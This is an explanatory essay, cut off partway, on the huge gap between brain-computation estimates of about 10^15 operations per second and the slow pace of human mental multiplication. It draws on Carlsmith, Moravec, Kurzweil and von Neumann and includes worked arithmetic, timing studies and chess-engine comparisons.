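# Why people multiply so slowly if the brain computes so fast

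## How large the gap is between mental multiplication and estimates of brain computation

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical impulses. Since at least the 1950s, researchers have made brain-compute estimates, which are figures for how many operations per second the brain performs or how many a computer would need to match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used such estimates to forecast when computer hardware would catch up with the brain. Many published estimates are within a few powers of ten of 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second.

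Mental arithmetic is very slow compared with estimates of how fast the brain computes. An adult multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes most of a minute, completes less than one elementary step per second, and often gets the answer wrong. A pocket calculator does the same multiplication at once, with a tiny fraction of the computing capacity that these estimates give the brain. Some people take this as a sign that the estimates are far too high. Others reply that arithmetic is a poor test of what the brain can compute. To evaluate either view, we need to know how large the gap is, which depends on which operations we count in the arithmetic and in the brain.

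### Where the figure of 10^15 comes from

An operation is any step from inputs to an output that an analyst chooses to treat as basic. For computers, the usual choice is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine does per second. Older work often uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second.

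The brain has no such obvious unit. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) thought neither MIPS nor millions of FLOPs quite suitable and proposed counting events at synapses, the junctions between neurons. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical impulse that travels along its output fibre to its synapses with other neurons. There, it usually triggers the release of chemicals that slightly raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a "spike through synapse", and most estimates of brain computation count these events.

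The fullest recent treatment is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Its basic calculation has three inputs:

- **Synapses.** Each neuron has about 1,000 to 10,000 of them, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain.
- **Spikes.** Each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.
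- **Operations per spike.** One FLOP may be enough, since the immediate effect of a spike is to add a certain amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, and a computer can model that as a single addition.

The low ends multiply to 10^13 FLOP/s and the high ends to 10^15.

Energy limits the average spike rate, even though some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Merkle, writing earlier, assumed 10 impulses per second at each of 10^15 synapses, which gives 10^16 synapse operations per second. Merkle also made an estimate from energy use. Moving an impulse one millimetre along a nerve fibre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so a brain with 10 watts for signalling could move impulses a total of at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres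 each second. If a signal meets about one synapse per millimetre, that allows at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

10^15 is at the top of Carlsmith's simplest count and a little below Merkle's figures. Allowing more computation for learning and for how neurons determine when to fire widens Carlsmith's range to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, within which Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. These estimates count what the brain's parts do, an approach Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method. The functional method starts from the computation a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Merkle's version gave only 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

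The rough agreement among these numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. As Carlsmith points out, most mechanistic estimates multiply the same two quantities, so if that approach is wrong, they are all wrong. Published estimates also vary widely, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s in AI Impacts' review page *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Some of the high estimates are for a much more detailed task, such as the figure of 10^25 for emulating the brain down to its metabolism.

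Merkle estimates how many synaptic events occur in the brain per second, whereas Carlsmith estimates how much computation a computer would need to match the brain. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that the brain performs anything like a FLOP. The two estimates are close because both count each spike through a synapse as one operation. Below, "credited capacity" means 10^15 operations per second on either reading, but the distinction matters because a brain could carry 10^15 synaptic events each second and still be unable to use them for 10^15 additions of its owner's choosing.

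### One multiplication, counted

The human side of the comparison needs a unit too. An arithmetic step, as used here, is one single-digit product, single-digit addition or carry within a longer calculation. Take 368 × 457, worked as schools teach it on paper:

```
      368
    × 457
   ------
     2576
    1840
   1472
   ------
   168176
```

The top line, 368 × 7, begins with 8 × 7 = 56, which leaves 6 to write and 5 to carry. Next, 6 × 7 = 42, and adding the carried 5 makes 47, which leaves 7 to write and 4 to carry. Finally, 3 × 7 = 21, and adding the carried 4 makes 25. This partial product, 2,576, takes three digit products and two carry additions. Multiplying 368 by 5 and by 4 takes the same number of steps each, so all three lines need nine digit products and six carry additions.

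The next stage is to add up the columns. The units column has only a 6. The tens need one addition (7 + 0), the hundreds two (5 + 4 + 2 = 11, carry 1), the thousands three (2 + 8 + 7 + 1 = 18, carry 1) and the ten-thousands two (1 + 4 + 1 = 6). The leading 1 comes straight down. That makes eight additions, or ten steps if each of the two carries counts as a step. Calculating the whole product, 168,176, takes about 25 steps.

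Most ordinary people seem to go through these steps even when they multiply without paper. Hope's doctoral dissertation, *Characteristics of unskilled, skilled and highly skilled mental calculators*, compared 15 skilled and 15 unskilled students chosen from 280 in the senior years of secondary school. It found that most of the unskilled students relied heavily on methods better suited to writing, while the skilled ones looked for shortcuts in the particular numbers. Direct evidence also supports treating the step as a unit of time. Dansereau and Gregg (1966), in *An information processing analysis of mental multiplication*, scored problems by counting the multiplications, additions, carries and "holds" that the paper method requires. The scores correlated highly with the time people took to solve the problems in their heads, and working aloud or in silence made no apparent difference.

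### How long it takes

Psychologists have mostly timed smaller problems than 368 × 457, so its time has to be estimated from theirs. The smallest are single-digit products, which adults largely recall from memory. Dallaway, in *Memory for Multiplication Facts*, gives about one second for 7 × 8. Other measured times are longer. In *The number of different digits determines solution and verification of multiplication problems*, 41 participants solved all the products of the digits 2 to 9, and the *Supplemental Data and Analyses* give mean times of roughly 1.8 to 2.4 seconds, depending on how many different digits a problem contained.

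According to World Mental Calculation, a website for competitive calculators, a typical person who can multiply a spoken two-digit number by a single digit in 3 seconds will need 20 to 30 seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers, such as 34 × 78. By the counting rule above, 34 × 78 has about ten steps, so the person does a third to half a step per second. At that rate, 368 × 457 would take 50 to 75 seconds. The website's figures are a coach's rule of thumb, not experimental results, but laboratory results are consistent with them. Krause, Dresler and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, gave six Oxford postgraduates in mathematical subjects 40 products each, the hardest of them similar in size to 669 × 86. The study was testing electrical brain stimulation, but even under sham stimulation the students got only 68% right. Every session ran longer than the 20 minutes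 allotted to stimulation, so each problem took more than 30 seconds on average, including typing and rests.

The closest measurement to a three-digit product comes from a phone app for practicing arithmetic. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, released the app, which they named after Moravec, and collected answers from 513 people over two weeks. Six of them spent many hours a day on it and solved more than 2,000 problems each. By the end they could square a three-digit number in less than a minute. Squaring is the easier task because the app taught a shortcut: x² = (x − a)(x + a) + a². With a = 32, the square of 368 becomes 336 × 400 + 32², which avoids most of the nine digit products. The app offered no such shortcut for 368 × 457.

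Forty seconds is therefore a fast time for someone without special training. It is still a useful round figure because it errs toward overstating the brain's speed. Doing 25 steps in 40 seconds is about 0.6 steps per second.

That rate also assumes a correct answer, which is optimistic. In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2016) gave 47 adults, most of them university students in Taiwan, problems of four sizes with no time limit. Accuracy fell from 92% on two digits by one to 86% on three by one, 73% on four by one and 60% on two by two. The researchers had chosen the sizes to increase the number of steps, and with it the load on working memory, which holds a few items, such as partial products, for some seconds. If people get a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, each step succeeds about 95% of the time, and all the steps in a 25-step problem would succeed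 in only about 27% of attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because a longer problem leaves more partial results to remember. Counting failed attempts would make people's rate of useful steps several times lower.

### The gap, and what the choice of unit does to it

The brain performs an estimated 10^15 operations per second, while a person multiplying mentally completes 0.6 arithmetic steps per second, so the ratio is about 1.6 × 10^15. At the estimated rate, the brain would perform 4 × 10^16 operations in the 40 seconds the multiplication takes. A chip can compute the same product with one FLOP.

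Differences between people are small relative to the size of the gap. For someone who needs three minutes, the gap is about 7 × 10^15. World Mental Calculation's *Marc Jornet Sanz interview* (2018) describes a record of ten products of eight-digit numbers in under three minutes. That is nearly four digit products per second, about seventeen times the rate of the 40-second adult, but the gap is still around 10^14.

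The choice of unit matters more. One fair objection is that a digit step is a much larger operation than a spike. A digit step involves recognising two symbols, recalling a fact about them and storing the result, while a spike crossing a synapse changes a voltage slightly. Perhaps the person's work should be counted in smaller units.

Logic gates, the simplest working parts of a chip, provide about the smallest unit for counting computation. As Carlsmith notes, a FLOP is a series of much simpler logic operations. In binary, 368 and 457 each take nine digits. A circuit that multiplies them by the pencil-and-paper method in base two needs 81 gates to form the one-bit products and about 330 more to add them up, or roughly 400 gate operations in all. A standard 32-bit floating-point multiplier needs more than 3,000 gates just to multiply the 24 binary digits of precision in each number. We can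 generously assume that a person who finishes the product of 368 and 457 in 40 seconds has done the equivalent of all 400 or so gate operations.

| What counts as one unit of the person's work | Units per second | Ratio to 10^15 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole product, 368 × 457 | 0.025 | 4 × 10^16 |
| One arithmetic step | 0.6 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| One gate operation, nine-bit multiplier | about 10 | about 10^14 |
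| One gate operation, 24-bit multiplier | about 80 | about 10^13 |

The ratio shrinks by a factor of about 3,000 from the top row to the bottom, but it remains enormous. The lower rows are also inconsistent, because they break the person's work into gate operations but leave the brain's 10^15 operations unconverted. If each of the brain's operations is a FLOP, it also consists of many gate operations. Even adding two eight-bit numbers takes about 40. Converting both sides brings the nine-bit ratio back up to about 4 × 10^15, close to the ratio for arithmetic steps. The smaller ratios hold only if a spike through a synapse is equivalent to a single gate operation. That view is reasonable, but it also requires lowering the estimate of the brain's capacity in FLOP/s.

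### Three places to look for an explanation

A ratio of this size calls for an explanation, and a simple relation helps to sort the candidates:

**steps per second = credited capacity × share of the brain engaged ÷ cost per step**

The share is the fraction of the brain's estimated capacity used for the multiplication, excluding what goes to seeing, breathing, sitting upright and everything else the brain does at the same time. Dividing the estimated operations in this share by the number of arithmetic steps completed gives the operations per step. If the whole brain worked on 368 × 457, each step would take 1.6 × 10^15 operations, the same number as the gap. If only one hundredth of it did, each step would take 1.6 × 10^13.

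The relation is true by definition, but it helps separate three explanations for slow arithmetic that are easily confused. The estimate of the brain's capacity may be too high. The estimate may be right, but with very little of that capacity available for arithmetic. Or much of the brain may be engaged, but each step may be extremely wasteful, as it would be in a computer that simulated a pocket calculator atom by atom. Timing people cannot distinguish among these explanations, because it measures only the left-hand side, and many combinations of values on the right would give 0.6.

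Some combinations are more credible than others, however. If the estimates are too high, lowering the brain's credited capacity a hundredfold to 10^13 operations per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, still leaves a gap of 1.6 × 10^13. At 10^12, the lowest figure on AI Impacts' list, the gap is 1.6 × 10^12. For overestimation alone to explain the gap, the brain's true capacity would have to be less than one operation per second, assuming that every part of the brain is at work and each step takes one operation.

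It is also hard to explain the gap entirely by assuming that only a small share of the brain works on the multiplication. If a single neuron did all of it, with 10,000 synapses each receiving one spike per second, that neuron would perform 10,000 operations per second. At 0.6 steps per second, it would use about 16,000 operations per step, while the nine-bit circuit uses about 17 gate operations for each of the same 25 steps. On the standard count, then, some of the gap must come from the number of operations used per step, even if the share is as absurdly small as one neuron. The way to avoid that conclusion is to deny that most spikes through synapses amount to useful operations, which again raises the question of whether the brain has the estimated capacity at all.

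## Moravec: evolution built the brain for seeing and moving, not for arithmetic

Hans Moravec, who built robots that navigate by sight at Carnegie Mellon University, believed that the brain is enormously powerful even though people are terrible at arithmetic. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that emulating a whole brain would take ten trillion (10^13) arithmetic operations per second, but he applied that figure only to the things the nervous system does efficiently. He then compared people with the average computers of the day. The computers were a million times more powerful at arithmetic, about equal to people at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. Relative to these computers, people were 10^12 times more powerful at seeing than at arithmetic.

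Robot builders had discovered this imbalance in the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers whose programs solved reasoning problems about as well as college freshmen. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec blamed a shortage of computing power. He estimated that a PDP-10, a common laboratory computer, was about 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision, based on how long it took to perform one simple operation on an image. Computers had seemed powerful because people compared them with human clerks.

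Moravec argued that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for those tasks. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and written calculation is much younger still. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage reprinted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. The observation that what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox.

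### From the retina to the whole brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives a higher estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. The estimate starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do similar work, so comparing the two gives a rough way to convert nerve tissue into equivalent computing power.

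1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals a difference in light, over space or time, in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections of edges or motion per image.
2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which gives 10 million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
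4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS.

This is the functional method, so the estimate does not depend on how many spikes the tissue uses. The total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons, which Moravec conceded is probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His estimate assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

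The fourth step is the weakest. Moravec had already estimated the retina's computation at a billion operations per second in 1991, but had then multiplied by only 10,000, so the whole increase from 10^13 to 10^14 comes from the change in scaling factor. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998) appeared with Moravec's replies in the journal that published the 1998 paper. One commentator, Anders Sandberg, preferred to scale by the number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would reduce the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small by one or two powers of ten, but the ratio implies that it is too large. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, with the same materials and energy. He also admitted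 that the retina is not typical. It has to be thin and transparent, which may have led evolution to pack in more computation than usual, or prevented better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

Sandberg also tried counting spikes, and got 10^16 events per second. Moravec rejected the whole approach: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." By that standard, the parts of the brain that do long multiplication rate very low, however busy their neurons are. Moravec accepted this, and put people's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second. That agrees well with the 0.6 arithmetic steps per second of an adult working out 368 × 457.

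The functional method therefore gives 10^14 when the retina is the sample and about 1 when arithmetic is. Moravec trusted the retina because evolution had a long time to make it efficient. Extending that efficiency to the rest of the brain also assumes that neurons elsewhere do about as much work as those in the visual system. In his 1976 essay, Moravec argued that natural selection would tend to remove idle or redundant neurons because they would waste energy. This makes it likely that most neurons do something useful for the animal, but it does not establish that reproducing their work would take a computer as much computation as vision does.

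### Why a powerful brain struggles with sums

*Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) gives the fullest account of what goes wrong, using the example of a clerk doing paperwork. The clerk recognises written digits with faculties that once identified berries and mushrooms, handles a pencil as hunters handled sticks, and learns to multiply as villagers learned procedures for cooking and making tents. But hunters and gatherers had to stay alert to everything around them, and a dropped berry hardly mattered. The clerk has to ignore the smell of the ink, the noise down the hall and worries about family, because one missed digit can ruin the calculation. On this account, clerical work is tiring mainly because the clerk must suppress so much mental activity, while the calculation itself uses very little.

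Moravec compared mental calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are visible only when the water is calm. A shallow pan is better for making ripples, just as a few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator could add faster and more reliably than a person. The brain's deeper processes do sometimes help with arithmetic. In long division, people use a sense of proportion to guess the next digit of the answer, while a mechanical calculator has to subtract repeatedly.

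The clerk uses only a tiny share of the brain on the sum, but Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) describes the waste differently. There, tens of billions of neurons in the visual and motor systems all strain to process about one digit per second, so a large share of the brain is at work. At 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, ten billion neurons can do the equivalent of 10^13 instructions per second, so a step lasting 1.6 seconds would take about 1.6 × 10^13 instructions. The two descriptions are compatible if the visual system does its usual elaborate work on each digit and the sum uses only a small part of the result. But they imply different amounts of brain activity during multiplication, which brain imaging can test.

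According to Moravec's Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes what a few hundred, rewired for calculation, could do in milliseconds. If we compare one minute with one millisecond, that is about a billion times as many neurons working for roughly 60,000 times as long. Multiplying the two gives a possible waste factor of about 6 × 10^13, which is nearly all of the gap on Moravec's figures.

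The estimate of a few hundred neurons is reasonable if one neuron can do the work of one logic gate, since the nine-bit circuit for 368 × 457 needs about 400 gates. The estimate of milliseconds is optimistic, because signals in such a circuit pass through dozens of gates one after another and a neuron needs about a millisecond to fire. But even a tenth of a second would be 400 times faster than the adult who takes 40 seconds. Nobody can rewire a brain this way, but the example shows that slow arithmetic need not mean weak components.

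Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, illustrates the same point. It relied on chips that could only analyse chess positions. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else, so someone who tested it on payroll calculations would have underestimated its chess hardware by a factor of 3,000. The corresponding factor for the brain would be 10^14. The comparison therefore shows that Moravec's explanation is possible, but not that a gap of that size is likely.

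The novelty of arithmetic can't explain the gap by itself, because writing is only about five thousand years old and practised readers still take in several words per second. The difference must be how well an older ability suits each task. Recognising a word is much like recognising any other familiar object, and a reader can miss a letter without losing the meaning. Multiplication requires following a long chain of exact steps and remembering intermediate results, and few tasks in our ancestors' environment were like that.

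### Does chess support the estimate?

Moravec used chess to check his estimate that the brain computes at 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Together these give 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or roughly 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his estimate. Since Kasparov and Deep Blue played at nearly the same level, Kasparov's brain must have been doing chess with an efficiency of about 1/30. Moravec found that plausible for perhaps the best player ever, and took it as support for his estimate, which he had derived from the retina. He added in *Power and Presence* (1998) that hardly anyone else could be that efficient.

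But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec obtained 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate that the match was supposed to confirm. If the estimate had been a thousand times higher, the efficiency would have been 1/30,000, which would have sounded just as plausible for a game that evolution never prepared anyone to play. At most, the argument counts against estimates below 3 million MIPS, and only if no program can play as well with less computing power. The match was also an imprecise measurement. AI Impacts notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that Deep Blue's victory does not imply that it was the stronger player overall.

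Later programs need far less computing power than Deep Blue did. Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, played at about Kasparov's level in simulations that limited it to roughly 70 MIPS, the speed of a desktop processor sold in 1994. The simulated machine had more memory than a real one would have had, and the program's rating came from games against other programs. But even if it needed ten times more computing power, that would still be thousands of times less than Deep Blue's. If 70 MIPS is enough, Kasparov's efficiency was less than one in a million. Moravec held a similar view in 1991, that average computers were about equal to people at chess but a million times less powerful than the brain.

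| Task | Computing power that matches a person | Fraction of 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, if the whole brain is as efficient as the retina | 100 million MIPS | 1, by assumption |
| Kasparov's chess, judged by Deep Blue | 3 million MIPS | 1/30 |
| Kasparov's chess, judged by Stockfish 8 | about 70 MIPS | about 1/1,400,000 |
| Arithmetic | under a millionth of a MIPS | under 10^-14 |

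The two chess rows describe the same player, so the factor of about 40,000 between them is entirely due to better programming. A figure of this kind is the computing power needed by the best program written so far, and a better program can lower it. For the retina, better programming could lower Moravec's 1,000 MIPS by a factor of 100 at most, because each of the 10 million detections per second must take at least one instruction. The whole-brain figure has no such lower limit, because a program might achieve what the brain achieves without reproducing its edge detections. Moravec acknowledged that humanlike intelligence might be possible on the computers of 2000, though finding such a program might be superhumanly difficult.

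Arithmetic stays at the bottom of the table in any case. A chip already does a multiplication with one FLOP, so better programming could save little. Even if we cut Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 100, the brain's efficiency at arithmetic is still only about 10^-12.

Moravec's 1991 evidence for this end of the scale was weaker than his conclusion. He cited William Shanks, who took several years to calculate 707 digits of pi. Shanks published them in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec called Shanks's work unaided, but Shanks stored his intermediate results on paper. The number of digits is also a poor measure of the work, because doubling the digits roughly quadruples the labour with the kind of series Shanks used. Timings of people multiplying in their heads are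 better evidence, and they support Moravec's later figure.

### Have machines mastered the oldest skills last?

If skills that took longer to evolve are harder for machines, computers should master research mathematics before housework. Moravec pictured this order as a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared improving computers to a flood that had covered the lowlands around 1950 and reached the foothills by the 1990s. At that rate, it would cover the peaks within another fifty years.

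In late 2026 the order looks broadly right. OpenAI's models have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026), and the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991 (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). Robots are less reliable at work that people find much easier. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Robots do better on narrower jobs. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid picking and packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, but this was a proof of concept with a fixed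 task that is routine for human packers.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, had predicted this order two years earlier, placing the abstract parts of mathematics and science among the next tasks computers would master and the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons later. But Erdil considered Moravec's explanation incomplete, because communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil argued that how strongly natural selection favoured improvement in a skill matters as well as how long it had to act. Erdil also noted that the human genome, at about 3 billion base pairs, is much too small to specify 100 trillion synapses. Evolution can therefore have supplied only the brain's general layout, its ways of learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

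If evolution did not supply the skill of seeing ready-made, a child's brain has to learn much of it, helped by a suitable layout and constant practice from birth. People practise multiplication far less. The brain's inefficiency at arithmetic might therefore come partly from lack of practice and partly from a layout that no amount of practice can overcome, and Moravec's argument does not show how much each contributes.

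*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* is more critical, objecting mainly that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they naturally seem to support the paradox. Computer vision also fits the evolutionary account poorly. Recognising objects is among the oldest skills, but machines improved at it dramatically around 2012, long before they could do research mathematics.

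The essay's scepticism about superhuman reasoning has held up poorly in mathematics, but the essay also contains a rival explanation for the order in which machines acquired skills, which is that they improve fastest where feedback is quick and accurate. Software can check a formal proof automatically, so a model can attempt millions of proofs and learn which ones work. A robot learning to load a dishwasher gets feedback slowly, and its mistakes can break dishes. Erdil also gives plentiful training data as a separate reason why some skills were automated early. On the evidence of 2026, feedback and data explain the lead of mathematics over robotics at least as well as evolutionary age does, and they explain the early success of computer vision better.

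Moravec predicted the order of progress better than the dates or methods. In 1991 he predicted that general-purpose robots would clean bathrooms and cook meals between 2000 and 2010, and that reasoning robots would not arrive until the 2030s. By 2009, according to Grace (2015), he expected computers to take another 20 to 30 years to match the brain. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he had also doubted that reasoning programs would ever acquire broad common sense, and expected it to come from robots that first learned to see and move. Language models instead learned to discuss everyday life from text, without first learning to see or move.

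The amount of computing the new proofs require matters more for judging the brain's capacity than their date. Moravec thought that abstract thought was intrinsically easy, and wrote in 1991 that the parts of it that programs had imitated were only about a millionth of the problem. But the models that prove major theorems run on large numbers of data-centre chips, and Erdil puts just one such chip, the H100, at about the processing power of a whole brain. Programs that need less computing may follow, as they did in chess. Moravec grouped research mathematics with arithmetic among the recent skills that people do badly. People clearly waste nearly all of the brain's capacity when they multiply three-digit numbers, but so far there is no sign that mathematicians do so in their research.

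## Kurzweil and von Neumann: slow, parallel and imprecise parts suit exact calculation badly

Moravec traced slow arithmetic to the brain's history, but Ray Kurzweil traced the brain's weakness at step-by-step reasoning to how it is built. Neurons are slow, and the brain compensates by running an enormous number of them at once. This works well for recognising a face, because a network can make many small judgements about the image at the same time, but badly for a long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. John von Neumann, the mathematician who set out the basic design of the modern computer, had reached a similar view in the 1950s. He also argued that nerve signals are too imprecise for long calculations.

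### Kurzweil's estimate

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), Kurzweil started from 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. At 200 calculations per second per connection, the total is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He used the same figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). His later estimates were mostly lower. He gives 10^14 to 10^16 for his 2005 book and 10^14 for a later one, *How to Create a Mind*.

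The weakness in the 1992 calculation is its rate of 200 per second, which the brain does not have the energy to sustain at every connection. Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second would reduce the total to between 10^13 and 10^14.

Kurzweil's main example of the brain's strengths and weaknesses was chess. He wrote that a master memorises about 50,000 situations and recognises which one the current position most resembles, but has time to consider only a few dozen positions per move. A computer of the time examined between a million and a billion. Kurzweil concluded that people lack both the precise memory and the mental speed to search as computers do. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote more generally that people are formidable at recognising patterns, while machines can recall billions of facts exactly and repeat a skill quickly and accurately without tiring. These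 passages do not mention arithmetic, but multiplying three-digit numbers plainly requires the abilities he attributed to machines.

Slow neurons alone cannot explain the gap, because Kurzweil's estimate already accounts for their speed. A brain that performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second with slow parts can do as much as a computer that reaches the same rate with fast parts, as long as the task lets the parts work in parallel. The explanation therefore depends on multiplication having to proceed one step at a time.

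### How many steps can the brain take in a row?

In 1982 the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard objected that cognitive scientists modelled the mind almost entirely on conventional serial computers, which do one thing at a time. Their argument is now known as the 100-step limit. People can recognise an object or understand a word in about half a second, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At 5 milliseconds per step, the brain must finish such a task in about 100 successive steps, though each step can involve millions of neurons.

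Such limits helped inspire connectionism, the study of networks of simple, neuron-like units. Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, trace the field to the observation that large, densely connected networks can solve some complex tasks in a modest number of sequential steps. Kurzweil used a slower cycle of just under 20 milliseconds and estimated that recognizing an object takes about 150 milliseconds. He wrote that even when people think something over, the brain goes through hundreds or thousands of cycles at most, while a computer goes through billions.

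Mental multiplication is well within these limits. The adult who takes 40 seconds over 368 × 457 has time for 8,000 successive neural steps of 5 milliseconds. Each of the 25 arithmetic steps lasts 1.6 seconds, long enough for 320 neural steps. During one neural step, a brain with a capacity of 10^15 operations per second can perform 5 × 10^12 operations. The gap of 1.6 × 10^15 is the product of these two numbers:

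**320 neural steps in a row × 5 × 10^12 operations at the same time**

If recalling 8 × 7 and adding a carry required 320 neural steps in a row, that would explain the factor of 320. It would still leave a factor of 5 × 10^12, which comes from parallel operations that contribute nothing to the answer.

Von Neumann's figures show that even a serial machine made of neurons could calculate faster than a person. In his unfinished lectures, *The Computer & the Brain*, von Neumann (1958) compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of the day. A neuron needs about 15 milliseconds to respond and recover, which made it 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than the electronic parts. A large computer contained 3,000 to 30,000 active parts, of which 300 to 2,000 did the arithmetic. The fastest computers performed an arithmetical operation about every 20 microseconds, typically on numbers of ten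 or twelve digits. If neurons replaced the electronic parts and everything else stayed the same, each operation would take 0.2 to 2 seconds. The machine would use at most 30,000 neurons and still be at least 20 times faster than the adult was with three-digit numbers.

### Two or three digits of precision

Von Neumann's other argument is about how nerves represent quantities. A stronger stimulus makes a nerve fibre fire more often, usually between 50 and 200 times per second, so the firing rate represents the size of the quantity. Reading that rate to one part in 100 takes about 100 pulses, or half a second to two seconds on a single fibre. Von Neumann concluded that the nervous system is precise to only two or three decimal digits.

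That is far too little precision for a long calculation on a conventional computer, because errors grow in two ways. If each operation adds a small random error, the total error after N operations is about √N times the size of a single one. Later operations can also magnify earlier errors. If each operation increases the existing error by 5%, 425 in a row multiply it by a billion. Computers of the 1950s therefore carried ten or twelve digits even when the user needed only three in the answer. Von Neumann reasoned that the brain must avoid long chains of arithmetic, and gave the example of the retina, which reorganises the whole visual image in only three successive synapses.

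In a foreword to the book's second edition, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that a brain that worked like a serial digital computer would be a "computational tortoise" because its parts are slow and a "computational dunce" because they are imprecise. They concluded that the brain must work differently, with vast numbers of synapses acting at once.

Von Neumann's argument was about how the nervous system computes in general, but it is easy to apply to 368 × 457. Suppose the brain represented each number by a firing rate accurate to 1%, and 25 operations each added a random error of that size. The error in the result would be about 5%, or more than 8,000 either way on an answer of 168,176. Such a brain could produce a rough estimate but almost never the exact product.

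People multiply using digits instead. A digit has only ten possible values, so a signal accurate to one part in 100 is more than good enough to tell a 6 from a 7. Digits also stop small errors from building up. If a signal for 6 drifts to 6.2, the next stage can treat it as 6 and pass on a clean copy. Electronic computers get exact answers from imperfect voltages in the same way. Von Neumann's argument explains why the brain can't calculate exactly with firing rates alone, but it doesn't explain why working with digits is so slow.

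### Multiplying in a few layers

Multiplication can be done in parallel, though long multiplication looks serial because schools teach it that way. The components that multiply best resemble simple neurons. Von Neumann warned that not every serial procedure can be made parallel, because some operations must wait for the results of others.

A threshold gate adds up its inputs, counting some more heavily than others and some negatively, and switches on if the total reaches a set level. This is the standard simplified model of a neuron. In a circuit of these gates, all the gates in a layer work at once, so the number of layers determines how long the circuit takes.

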